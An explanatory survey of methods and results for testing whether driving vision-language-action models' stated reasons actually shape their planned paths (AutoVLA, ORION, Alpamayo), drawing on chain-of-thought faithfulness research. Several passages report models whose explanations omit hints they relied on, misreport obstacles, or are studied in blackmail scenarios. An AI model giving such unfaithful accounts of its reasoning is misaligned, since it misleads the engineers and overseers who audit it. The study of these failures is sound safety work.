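# Counterfactual and intervention tests of whether driving models' stated reasons are faithful

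## Driving models that state their reasons, and what would make the reasons faithful

Some recent self-driving systems, called driving vision-language-action models (driving VLAs), use the same camera images to produce both a written reason for the car's next action and the path it will take. The path, or trajectory, is a series of future positions, usually covering the next two to six seconds. The reasoning text, also called the rationale or chain of thought, describes the scene, the planned action and the reason for it. For example, as the car approaches a crossing, a driving VLA might output "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" along with 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, that bring the car to a halt.

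Anyone who reads that sentence beside that path will infer that the pedestrian affected the manoeuvre, so the car would have driven on if the crosswalk had been empty, and that the stated reason contributed to the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, test these two claims separately, because either can be true without the other. If the model brakes because of the pedestrian in the images, and the sentence it writes has no effect on the path, only the first claim is true. If the model hallucinates a pedestrian, writes a sentence about it and bases the path on that sentence, only the second is true. Both are false if the car was already slowing for a red light and would have stopped whatever was in the crosswalk and whatever the model wrote.

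The usual terms come from research on language models. A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separated the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes from them the point that only an intervention can establish faithfulness. Reading an explanation only tells you whether it is plausible. If a car stops while a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, an explanation that cites the pedestrian is plausible even if the car stopped for the light.

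Two years earlier, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues had made a similar distinction for driving models in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They called an explanation introspective if it draws on the internal state of the controller that drives the car, and a rationalisation if it works backwards from the controller's output. In their system, the text did not affect the driving. They tied the text generator's attention to the parts of the image that the controller had attended to, so that the text would describe those parts. On this view, a reason can be faithful without causing the action, just as an honest report written afterwards can be.

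Developers of driving VLAs claim that the stated reasons do more than honestly report a decision. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that the decisions in the text should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. In *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of its driving models, NVIDIA advertises the text as a way of making driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". That use requires faithful text, because a safety engineer who audits plausible but unfaithful reasons is not checking what produced the driving decision.

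### How the text can reach the path

The way developers connect a model's parts determines whether its text can influence the path. In the loosest arrangement, a separate captioner generates an explanation from the scene and the manoeuvre after the path has been produced, so the words cannot have helped to produce it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, call post-hoc rationalisation the core risk of text that describes a scene and justifies a decision. Such text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head (the part of a network that outputs movement) produced the path.

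A planning head can also run alongside the text without taking it as input. The text and the planned path may draw on the same camera images and nearly always agree, but changing the text cannot change the path. OmniDrive works this way, so Manalu and colleagues excluded it from their experiments.

Some systems pass very little language to the planner. In Senna, a language model gives a conventional planner only a short command such as "turn left". Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, object that this split keeps developers from training the reasoning and the planning together. It also poses a problem for faithfulness, because the planner never receives the reason behind the command, so a good reason and a bad reason for turning left would give the same path.

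The most frequently tested models generate the reasoning text first and then feed it to the part that outputs the path. Manalu and colleagues write this as two steps. Given a context *x*, the model samples reasoning text *c* with probability p(*c* | *x*), and then a trajectory *a* with probability p(*a* | *c*, *x*). The context consists of the camera frames, any text instructions and the vehicle history (the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration).

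The second *x* leaves open whether the text affects the path. The images and the vehicle history can affect the path directly as well as through the text, and nothing in the arrangement forces the network to use the text. A model in which p(*a* | *c*, *x*) equals p(*a* | *x*) for every possible sentence *c* would fit the same description. It would write its reason first and take it as input, but the reason would not affect the path. Generating the text first therefore allows it to influence the path, which is impossible with the captioner and the parallel head, but does not guarantee that it will.

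### The four models

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest design, treating driving as next-word prediction. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, and adds 2,048 action tokens to its vocabulary. Each action token represents a short movement, defined by a distance forward, a distance sideways and a change of heading. The model receives images from three front-facing cameras, a navigation instruction and the vehicle's history. It writes its reasoning word by word, then generates action tokens the same way, with each word or token depending on everything before it. In easy scenes, it can replace the reasoning with a short stock phrase.

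Zhou and colleagues trained AutoVLA on roughly 53,000 explanations of recorded drives, which they generated with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They gave the larger model the driver's true action as a hint, which reduced nonsensical answers. But because it was given the action before explaining it, its explanations are rationalisations in the 2018 sense, and AutoVLA learned to write explanations by imitating them.

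ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, runs its language model in four rounds at each driving step, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In the first three, the model answers questions about the general scene, the important objects and the driving decision, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next round. In the fourth, it processes the images and answers together and condenses them into a single planning token, which is a vector of numbers. A separate generative planner then decodes that token into a trajectory. The planner receives only the token, so the answers and images can affect the trajectory only through it, and training determines how much each contributes.

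Alpamayo-R1 writes much less, normally one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." NVIDIA calls this a chain of causation. The language backbone is a vision-language model named Cosmos-Reason. Once the sentence is complete, a diffusion action head starts from random noise and refines it, in ten steps by default, into 64 pairs of numbers, one for acceleration and one for the curvature of the path. Ordinary equations of motion convert these into positions. At every refining step the head reads the backbone's stored internal state for the entire sequence of images, vehicle history and text, so both the sentence and the images can affect the path directly. The images make up much more of that sequence. In an example setting in *Alpamayo-R1*, each image takes up 160 tokens, several times what a single sentence needs, although a small share of the input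 can still have a large influence.

The backbone learns to write the trajectory as 128 discrete tokens after the sentence stating the reason, but on the road those tokens go unused and the action head generates the path instead. NVIDIA also blocked the action head's training errors from flowing back into the backbone, so the part that writes the reason and the part that generates the path were trained partly separately.

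NVIDIA took more care than most to limit hindsight in the training sentences. Human annotators first identified possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then watched the next six seconds to label what the driver did. But these human-checked labels make up only about a tenth of the total. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, and although they were prompted to look for causes in the earlier footage, they also had access to the recorded trajectory.

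Alpamayo-1.5 followed in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), it has a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action head of 2.3 billion, and uses four cameras by default. The overall design is the same. The main addition is a round of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for, among other things, writing sentences that match its manoeuvres. The R1 paper also describes such a stage, but Manalu and colleagues report that the R1 model they tested had only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

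They go on to treat the pair as a comparison of training methods within one architecture, and that seems too clean. NVIDIA's card lists a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, for Alpamayo-1.5. If the two models respond differently to a change in their text, the reinforcement learning may be the cause, or the backbone may be. (NVIDIA has since renamed R1 "Alpamayo 1", and in August 2026 it released a 34-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which keeps the same backbone-and-action-head design.)

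### Measuring how far a path moves

Testing whether a sentence affects a path requires a measure of the distance between two paths. For example, a model might plan the next four seconds for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. With the pedestrian sentence in place, it plans to be 8, 14, 18 and 20 metres from the starting point at the end of each second, which is firm braking. With some other sentence, it plans to be at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. The gaps between the plans are 2, 6, 12 and 20 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of the gaps, here 10 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last gap, here 20 metres.

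These names include the word "error" because the formulas usually compare a model's path with the one a human driver took. Manalu and colleagues apply the same formulas to two paths from one model, one from before they change something and one from after. A large number then means that the change moved the path a long way. It does not show which path was better.

Developers often report minADE, a more lenient variant in which the model proposes several paths (six, in NVIDIA's case) and is scored only on the one closest to the human driver's. If the human braked for the pedestrian, a model can get a good minADE even if only one of its six paths brakes.

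Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop testing scores single predictions on a fixed recording, and each prediction starts from where the recorded car really was, whatever the model planned before. In closed-loop testing, the model's outputs steer a car, usually a simulated one, so each plan starts from where the last one left it. The results can differ greatly even when each plan looks harmless. For example, a recorded driver might hold a steady 10 metres per second, while a model replans every half-second and always plans to go 0.2 metres per second slower than the car's current speed. In open-loop testing, every six-second plan ends 1.2 metres short of the driver's position. In closed-loop testing, the reductions add up, and after six seconds and twelve plans the car has slowed to 7.6 metres per second and is 7.8 metres behind.

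Models with similar open-loop errors can perform very differently in closed-loop driving. On Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in the CARLA driving simulator, Fu and colleagues report an average open-loop error of 0.68 metres for ORION and 0.73 metres for UniAD-Base, an older system without a language model. In closed-loop driving, ORION scored 77.74 and UniAD-Base 45.81 on a scale that combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Closed-loop testing has its own simplifications. In the simulator that NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1, for example, the other cars and pedestrians replay their recorded movements and do not react to the car under test.

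### Why good driving and good text do not settle the matter

High scores for both driving and explanation do not show that a model's explanations are faithful, because the two are scored separately. Evaluators compare the text with reference answers and the trajectory with a recorded drive (or, in closed-loop tests, they count collisions and infractions), but neither score measures the connection between the text and the trajectory. If a pedestrian is plainly visible, the language part can describe the pedestrian correctly and the action head can brake correctly, each from the images alone. Agreement between the manoeuvre in the text and the one in the trajectory does not establish a connection either, because a common cause can produce both.

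A model may not even need the pedestrian to predict the path. A car that has been braking for the past second will probably go on braking, so a model can often predict the next few seconds of driving from vehicle history alone. Fu and colleagues warn that models readily overfit to the car's own state in open-loop evaluation. A model that did so would still score well for accuracy in many scenes, and its stated reason could still match the reference perfectly.

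The reference sentences also explain another driver's actions, not the model's. An annotator, human or machine, watched footage of that driver and wrote an informed guess about why they braked. A model that reproduces the guess has learned what people would say about the scene, which is useful and is roughly what plausibility means, but the match gives no information about the model's own computation.

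Models trained with reasoning drive better than models trained without it, which gives developers a better argument than high scores do. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a half-billion-parameter model had a minADE of 0.868 metres on difficult scenes, compared with 0.994 metres when trained on trajectories only. When Fu and colleagues added question-and-answer training to ORION, its driving score rose from 74.10 to 77.74 and the share of routes it completed successfully from 44.66% to 54.62%, while its open-loop error stayed at 0.68 metres.

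These gains are evidence that learning to explain improves a driving model. They are much weaker evidence that the model uses its explanation while it drives, because each comparison is between two models with different training. Learning to name hazards could improve the network's internal representation of the road, which the action head could then use without using the explanation itself. Tang and colleagues suggest, based on a group of methods that shorten the text or drop it at driving time, that textual reasoning may be most useful as a scaffold during training. If that holds for the models here, the reasoning would have helped during training, but the explanation shown on the screen could still have no effect on the driving.

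Testing whether a driving model's stated reasons are faithful means taking a single trained model, changing its stated reason or removing a pedestrian from the scene, and seeing whether its planned path changes when everything else stays the same. Several groups have done this since late 2025, and they disagree even about the same model.

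## What an intervention can and cannot prove about a stated reason

Rewriting a model's reasoning text and erasing the pedestrian from its images can give opposite results for the same model, even if neither experiment is wrong. A causal diagram shows why. In the diagram, *c* is the reasoning text, *a* is the trajectory, and *I* and *e* are two parts of the context *x*, the camera images and the vehicle history. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The images and the history have arrows to the text (*I*, *e* → *c*) and directly to the trajectory (*I*, *e* → *a*). It is uncertain whether there is also an arrow from the text to the trajectory (*c* → *a*). If there is, the pedestrian can slow the car both through the text and directly.

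### Total, direct and text-mediated effects

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 10 metres per second. With a pedestrian in the images (*I*₁), the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" (*c*₁) and plans to cover 20 metres in the next four seconds. When an experimenter erases the pedestrian (*I*₀), the model writes "keep speed, the road is clear" (*c*₀) and plans to cover 40 metres in the same time. The pedestrian's total effect on the plan is −20 metres.

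To find out how much of that passes through the sentence, the experimenter has to mix the two cases, feeding the model the images from one and the sentence from the other. If *d*(*I*, *c*) is the distance the model plans to cover for a given pair, and the vehicle history stays the same throughout, then:

- total effect = *d*(*I*₁, *c*₁) − *d*(*I*₀, *c*₀)
- direct effect, which bypasses the text = *d*(*I*₁, *c*₀) − *d*(*I*₀, *c*₀)
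- text-mediated effect = *d*(*I*₀, *c*₁) − *d*(*I*₀, *c*₀)

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the same formulas for the direct and text-mediated effects in language models. It replaces the pedestrian with a hint added to a question, and the distance with the probability of the hinted answer.

If the model plans 25 metres when it gets the visible pedestrian with the all-clear sentence, and 35 metres when it gets the empty road with the pedestrian sentence, the direct effect is −15 metres and the text-mediated effect is −5 metres, so a quarter of the braking comes through the text.

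The parts do not always add up to the total. Suppose that either a visible pedestrian or a sentence about one is enough to make the model brake fully, so that both mixed cases give 20 metres. Each effect is then −20 metres, and their sum is twice the total. The effect of the sentence now also depends on the images. Putting the pedestrian sentence over an empty road halves the planned distance, but putting the all-clear sentence over a visible pedestrian changes nothing, because the images alone make the model brake. A reasoning edit keeps the real images, with the pedestrian in view, so it would show no effect for this model even though a sentence alone can make it brake.

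Object removal measures the object's total effect on the path. Manalu and colleagues erase the object that the model's text cites, then let the model produce a new sentence and a new path. Any shift in the path could therefore come from the new sentence or directly from the changed scene. Restoring the original sentence after erasing the object would isolate the direct effect. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making language models' reasoning more faithful, uses a check of this kind. If changing the instruction still changes the answer while the reasoning stays the same, the instruction is affecting the answer without going through the reasoning.

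A reasoning edit measures the strength of *c* → *a* in one scene and for one replacement sentence. This strength equals a text-mediated effect of the pedestrian only if the replacement is what the model would have written on an empty road. If the experimenter inserts a sentence from another scene, such as one about speeding up to follow a car that isn't there, the edit tests more broadly whether text of any kind can change this path.

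An agreement rate measures none of these effects, because it is calculated without changing anything. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) shows how to measure the difference between agreement and effect. A language model first produces a structured intermediate result, from which a fixed rule determines the right decision. The experimenters count how often the model's decision matches its intermediate result, then alter that result and count how often the decision matches both before and after the change. If the first figure were 90% and the second 50%, then in 40% of cases the decision would have matched the original result but not the altered one.

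### Four models that brake for a pedestrian

Four hypothetical models receive the same scene, with a pedestrian in the crosswalk and a stopped van further down the road. All four write "slow down for the pedestrian" and plan to slow down.

The text-driven model uses the images to write its sentence, then plans its path from what the sentence means. The parallel model mentions the pedestrian and brakes because of the pedestrian in the images, but its sentence has no effect on its path. The hidden-cause model brakes for the van, which it never mentions, and its sentence has no effect on its path either. The wording-sensitive model brakes for the pedestrian in the images, but any change to its wording, regardless of meaning, also shifts its path by a few metres.

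| Test | Text-driven | Parallel | Hidden-cause | Wording-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sentence with the path | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Replace the sentence with "keep speed, the road is clear" | Stops braking | No change | No change | Path shifts |
| Reword the sentence, keeping its meaning | No change | No change | No change | Path shifts |
| Erase the pedestrian and run the model again | Stops braking | Stops braking | Still brakes | Stops braking |
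| Erase the van and run the model again | Still brakes | Still brakes | Stops braking | Still brakes |

No single row of the table separates all four models, but replacing the sentence, rewording it and erasing the pedestrian together do. Replacing the sentence doesn't separate the parallel model from the hidden-cause model. Erasing the pedestrian does, but it identifies only the hidden-cause model. Replacing the sentence may also fail to separate the text-driven model from the wording-sensitive one, because ADE measures how far a path moved but not in which direction. A paraphrase control, which subtracts the effect of rewording alone, separates those two.

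Erasing the van is the only test here that shows what the hidden-cause model responds to. A tester who erases only objects mentioned in the model's own explanation would have no reason to erase the van.

The parallel model's sentence is an accurate report, but it does not control the path. Real networks can combine this model with the text-driven one, so that some of the braking depends on the text and the rest does not. A tester should therefore expect a change of a few metres more often than a clear yes or no.

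### When erasing the pedestrian changes nothing

In the table, continued braking after the pedestrian is removed suggests a hidden cause. But a model whose stated reason was faithful can also keep braking.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits at a T-junction to turn left while two other cars approach. If the experimenter erases either approaching car, the car still waits for the other. Removing one at a time therefore makes both seem irrelevant, although they are the only reason the car is waiting. This is called overdetermination, which means that each of two causes is enough on its own to produce the action.

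In the crosswalk scene, a model that was slowing for the pedestrian might still slow for the van after the pedestrian is removed. If its new explanation is "slow down for the stopped van", the model may have had two reasons and given only one of them at first. If the new explanation is that the road is clear, but the car still brakes, the explanation omits whatever is causing the braking.

Lusvarghi and colleagues propose adding objects instead of removing them. They start from an empty road, add one object at a time and measure how far the planned path moves. At the T-junction, each approaching car would then count as relevant, because any one of them alone makes the self-driving car stop. They tested this in simulation on Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one example, a car turning across Autoware's route moved the planned path by an average displacement error (ADE) of 6.1 metres.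 A car that stopped to give way did not move it at all, although human annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled a car in that position as relevant.

Adding objects to an empty road can also miss some causes, because an object may matter only when another is present. Suppose a parked lorry blocks half the road and an oncoming car prevents the self-driving car from pulling around it. Removing the oncoming car from the real scene would show that it is why the self-driving car has to wait, but adding it to an empty road would change nothing. The method is harder to apply to a driving VLA. Lusvarghi and colleagues fed each object's position directly into Autoware's planning software, but testing a camera-based model requires a convincing image of the object.

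The vehicle history can also hide a cause. Manalu and colleagues erase the object from the images but leave the recorded history unchanged. If the car has already slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second for a pedestrian, the falling speeds remain in the input after the pedestrian is erased, and a model can keep braking based on them alone. The pedestrian did cause this braking, through the earlier speeds, but the edit removed only the pedestrian's influence through the images. Scenes in which the car has not yet begun to slow avoid the problem.

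*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal questions about driving scenes, accounts for history in its definition of a cause. An object is an active cause if its absence throughout the previous two seconds would have changed the car's present speed, acceleration or change of heading. The imagined car therefore has a different history too. An object is dormant if it has no such effect now, but a single physically possible change in the object could give it one within half a second. Any other visible object is a distractor. In the paper's example, a car drives through a green light, past a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant because they might step out, and the parked vehicle is a distractor.

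They also distinguish sustaining causes, which still constrain the car, from triggering causes, which did so only earlier in the two seconds. A pedestrian who has just reached the far kerb could be a triggering cause of continued braking. An explanation that cites this pedestrian might be right even though nobody is in the car's way any more.

The definition of an active cause rests on removal, so it works poorly for the T-junction, where neither approaching car would qualify. It also concerns what caused the recorded car's behavior, which may differ from what changes a model's path. In the crosswalk scene, the pedestrian could be an active cause of the human driver's braking but have no effect on the hidden-cause model.

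Distractors help check the opposite inference, from a changed path to a real cause. Erasing any object alters the image, and the model may react to the alteration itself. If erasing a parked car moves the path as far as erasing the pedestrian does, the tester has little reason to think the pedestrian mattered more than the car.

### When rewriting the sentence changes the path

If an experimenter replaces "slow down for the pedestrian" with "keep speed, the road is clear", and the planned distance rises from 20 metres to 35, the new sentence influenced the path, but the old one may not have. The model may brake for any visible pedestrian by default unless the text explicitly tells it to carry on. Testing a neutral sentence would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still plans 20 metres after "it is a sunny afternoon", the pedestrian sentence was probably not needed for the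 original braking.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) shows that text can steer a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The experimenters swapped an item named in the robot's instruction, which lowered its success rate. They then replaced its reasoning with reasoning that fitted the correct instruction, and recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss. When they left the instruction correct and made the swap in the reasoning instead, success fell by 20.8 points. Editing the reasoning can therefore have a large effect on this robot, but the size of the effect depends on what else is in the input. These tests don't measure how much the robot's own reasoning contributes on an ordinary run, when it already agrees with the instruction.

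Edits can also make text look less influential than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares ways of changing a sentence in a language model's reasoning, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing the sentence with a handwritten one, or with one taken from another model or from elsewhere in the same model's output, had little effect on how often it did either. The model often ignored or quickly overrode the new sentence. Resampling, in which the model generates the replacement itself, had much larger effects, and for some sentences it eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. For sentences about self-preservation, though, every method found little effect, so resampling does not automatically produce larger effects.

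This is a problem for driving tests, since a competent model would almost never write "the road is clear" with a pedestrian ahead. Resampling only partly solves it. If the pedestrian is in plain view, nearly every sampled sentence will mention the pedestrian, so the experimenter rarely gets the contrasting sentence the test needs. Resampling should work better in ambiguous scenes, where the model sometimes writes "nudge left" and sometimes "wait".

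A stricter criterion makes positive results more convincing. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer, and a language model passes only if its answer flips to that target, not if its accuracy merely declines. The driving equivalent would be to change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and require the path to move right. A model that merely reacts to changes in wording could occasionally pass by luck, but not consistently.

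### Where the tests came from

Driving researchers took most of these designs from 2023 work on language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)", or added a remark suggesting a particular answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias pointed to a wrong answer. The models wrote explanations for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

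They also ran the reverse test, on questions designed to expose social stereotypes. They took a piece of weak evidence that the models' explanations relied on, such as which of two people was fidgeting, and switched it from one person to the other. If the explanations were faithful, the models' answers should have changed. Erasing the pedestrian that a driving model cites is a similar test, because it checks whether the path is sensitive to something the text relies on. Erasing the van that the text doesn't mention corresponds to the test with reordered answers.

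Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for unmentioned causes. They trained a model to insert words that would change another model's prediction, then checked whether that other model's explanation mentioned them. In one case, adding "blue" to "a tall person in a suit" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation was that a man is not a tall person. On one dataset, the trained model and a random baseline together found insertions that changed the prediction but went unmentioned for up to 59% of examples. They warn that this is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness, and that an inserted word might change the prediction by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input.

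In their second test, they build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the prediction stays the same. This tests whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the prediction, whereas removing them tests whether they are needed. Lusvarghi and colleagues use a similar method, adding single objects to an empty road.

The reasoning edits go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers cut a language model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with rows of dots, then checked whether the answers changed. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Dots did not improve accuracy as real reasoning did, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just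 from extra computing time. The researchers designed each test to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful, and did not treat passing any of them as proof of faithfulness.

When researchers apply these tests to driving, they also have to decide how many metres a path must move to count as changed. An intervention nearly always moves the path a little, whereas a multiple-choice answer either flips or doesn't.

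### The dispute over what the tests show

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, draw the most sceptical conclusion from this research. They require a good justification to be causally relevant, reason soundly and disclose all relevant causes. A statement is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Text that affects the answer but omits other relevant causes is causal without being faithful. They worry that a self-driving car could detect a cyclist, misclassify it as a static sign and report "no obstacles ahead", leading engineers to look for the wrong fault. They estimate that 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

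Overdetermination inside the network is also a problem for the negation rule. Barez and colleagues describe models that reach an answer by several routes at once, so deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning about the square root of 144 still leaves the answer at 12. They take this as a sign that the model was not relying on the stated step, but the model may have used the step and had another route available. They also acknowledge that a reworded chain may be so unlike the model's training text that the model behaves unreliably.

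In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought), the blogger nostalgebraist had already argued that an explanation can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on its text, because a single earlier process may produce both, as in the parallel model. Dependence on the text isn't sufficient for faithfulness either, since the text could influence the answer through a code that human readers cannot see. The post also compares a text edit to a machine that takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then hands back control just before you name the language of Paris. If you say "French", you contradict the words it made you say and fail the test.

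The objection is stronger for driving models. If a tester edits a model's text to say that the road is clear and the model still brakes for a visible pedestrian, it has done the right thing, but the test would suggest that its text is irrelevant to its driving. A small effect from a false sentence may therefore mean that the model sensibly relies on its cameras over its text. Testers would learn more from edits that the images don't clearly contradict, such as changing which of two safe ways around an obstacle the text chooses.

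METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends reading a model's chain of thought on practical grounds. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks and calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar, perhaps higher than most safety analyses need. In the experiments, models could use clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. METR reports that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is reassuring about difficult reasoning, but a driving model may not need a scratchpad to brake for a pedestrian in plain view. If the result carries over to driving, it is more likely to do so at complicated junctions.

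Zaman and Srivastava give the most direct reply to Barez and colleagues. They gave language models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a wrong or right option, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In their main experiments, at least 80% of the explanations left out the hint, which makes them unfaithful by the usual test. When they replaced those explanations with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. With the professor hint, the effect carried through the explanation's text differed from zero for all three main models on every task, even though the text never mentioned the professor. They conclude that many such explanations are incomplete and that calling them unfaithful goes too far.

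They also found that drawing more explanations for the same question often produced one that mentioned the professor. For one model, the chance of getting at least one such explanation was close to 90% with 16 attempts. In the main experiments, that chance hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares, so incompleteness does not explain every missing mention. The judge model they used to detect mentions was also poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though their other results held when they kept only explanations without any of the hint's words.

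Part of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". If text transmits a hint without mentioning it, Barez and colleagues would call the text causal but incomplete, and therefore unfaithful. Their stricter usage seems better for a safety engineer. If a driving model's sentence about a pedestrian carried the van's influence to the path, the text would pass a mediation test, but the engineer would still look for the wrong cause.

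The measurements are also unreliable. Anthropic repeated Turpin's hint test on newer reasoning models in 2025, and Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Richard Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model, and the classifiers rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the explanations faithful. Agreement rates in driving also depend on the choice of classifier wherever a classifier decides which manoeuvre a sentence describes.

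*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that faithfulness tests may measure only whether a language model's outputs are consistent with one another, because researchers usually don't know how the model reached its answer and so have nothing to compare the explanation with. Such tests therefore can't certify that a driving VLA's stated reason fully accounts for its path, but they can test narrower claims. For example, NVIDIA wants the decisions in the text to condition or control the trajectory. If no change to those decisions moves the trajectory in the direction they describe, the claim that they condition or control it is false for the model under test, regardless of how else the model works.

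## Editing the reasoning text in recorded driving scenes

If the decisions in a driving model's reasoning text control its planned path, reversing a decision in the text should move the path even if the images stay the same. Manalu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They edited each model's reasoning text, kept the images, instructions and vehicle history the same, and measured how far the planned path moved.

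The scenes came from the held-out parts of two datasets. DriveLM adds notes on key objects and driving decisions to nuScenes, an older set of recordings, and its validation subset has 799 scenes. AutoVLA and ORION ran on these scenes because they take nuScenes-style input. The two Alpamayo models ran on 349 real driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset in their native input format. Only AutoVLA ran on both sets, so only its results can show how much the choice of scenes matters. The researchers used three random seeds and compared each edited run with an unedited run of the same scene and seed.

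### Five edits and a rewording

| Edit | What replaces the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" becomes an empty string |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" becomes rows of dots |
| Swap | The decision sentence from another scene | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" becomes advice to accelerate and keep up with the car in front |
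| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes a nudge to the right, past a truck on the left |
| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" becomes a statement that the way is clear and the car should keep its speed |

The "delete" and "filler" edits remove the meaning of the reasoning text without replacing it. The other three edits introduce a decision that differs from the original in speed, direction or both. The language model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the "mistake" versions. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, sorted sentences by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and direction (left, straight, right). The researchers used those labels to choose eligible scenes and donor sentences, and to check that the "mistake" and "negate" edits had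 changed the decision.

Any change of wording might shift a path a little, whatever the new words mean. To subtract that effect, Llama also paraphrased each text, using sample sentences from the same driving model as a guide to style. For an edit *T* in a scene *s*, the calculation has two steps:

- raw response: *d*<sub>T</sub>(*s*) = *D*(*a*<sub>T</sub>(*s*), *a*<sub>self</sub>(*s*))
- net effect: Δ<sub>T</sub>(*s*) = *d*<sub>T</sub>(*s*) − *d*<sub>paraphrase</sub>(*s*)

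Here *a*<sub>T</sub> is the path after the edit, *a*<sub>self</sub> is the path from the model's own unedited text, and *D* is the average or final displacement error (ADE or FDE) between them. If the "mistake" edit moves a path by 1.0 metre and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the net effect is 0.7 metres. The published figures are averages of these net effects.

As a re-injection control, the researchers also fed each model's unedited text back through the editing procedure. Edited and paraphrased texts both go through that procedure, so any disturbance it causes should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

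The paraphrase control is a strength of the design, but it subtracts distances without accounting for direction. If a paraphrase moves a path 0.4 metres to the left and an edit moves it 0.4 metres to the right, the net effect is zero, although the two paths are 0.8 metres apart. The control also doesn't match the amount of wording each edit changes. The subtraction may remove too much in the truck example, where the edit changes only two words but a paraphrase may change most of the sentence. It may remove too little for the "negate" template, which rewrites nearly everything.

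### Results as a share of the blank-camera response

Shifts in metres are hard to compare between models, partly because a longer plan has more time to diverge. A change in acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared moves the end of a three-second plan by 0.45 metres and the end of Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan by about 2 metres. Manalu and colleagues therefore also blanked each model's cameras, measured how far its path moved, and expressed the effects of editing the text as a share of that distance.

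For Alpamayo-1.5, the "mistake" edit, which reversed the stated decision, moved the path by an average of 0.639 metres more than the paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the edit had about a fifth of that effect (19.5%). At the end of the path, the corresponding distances were 2.09 and 9.26 metres.

The table gives the net ADE of each edit in metres, with its share of the blank-camera response in brackets.

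| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
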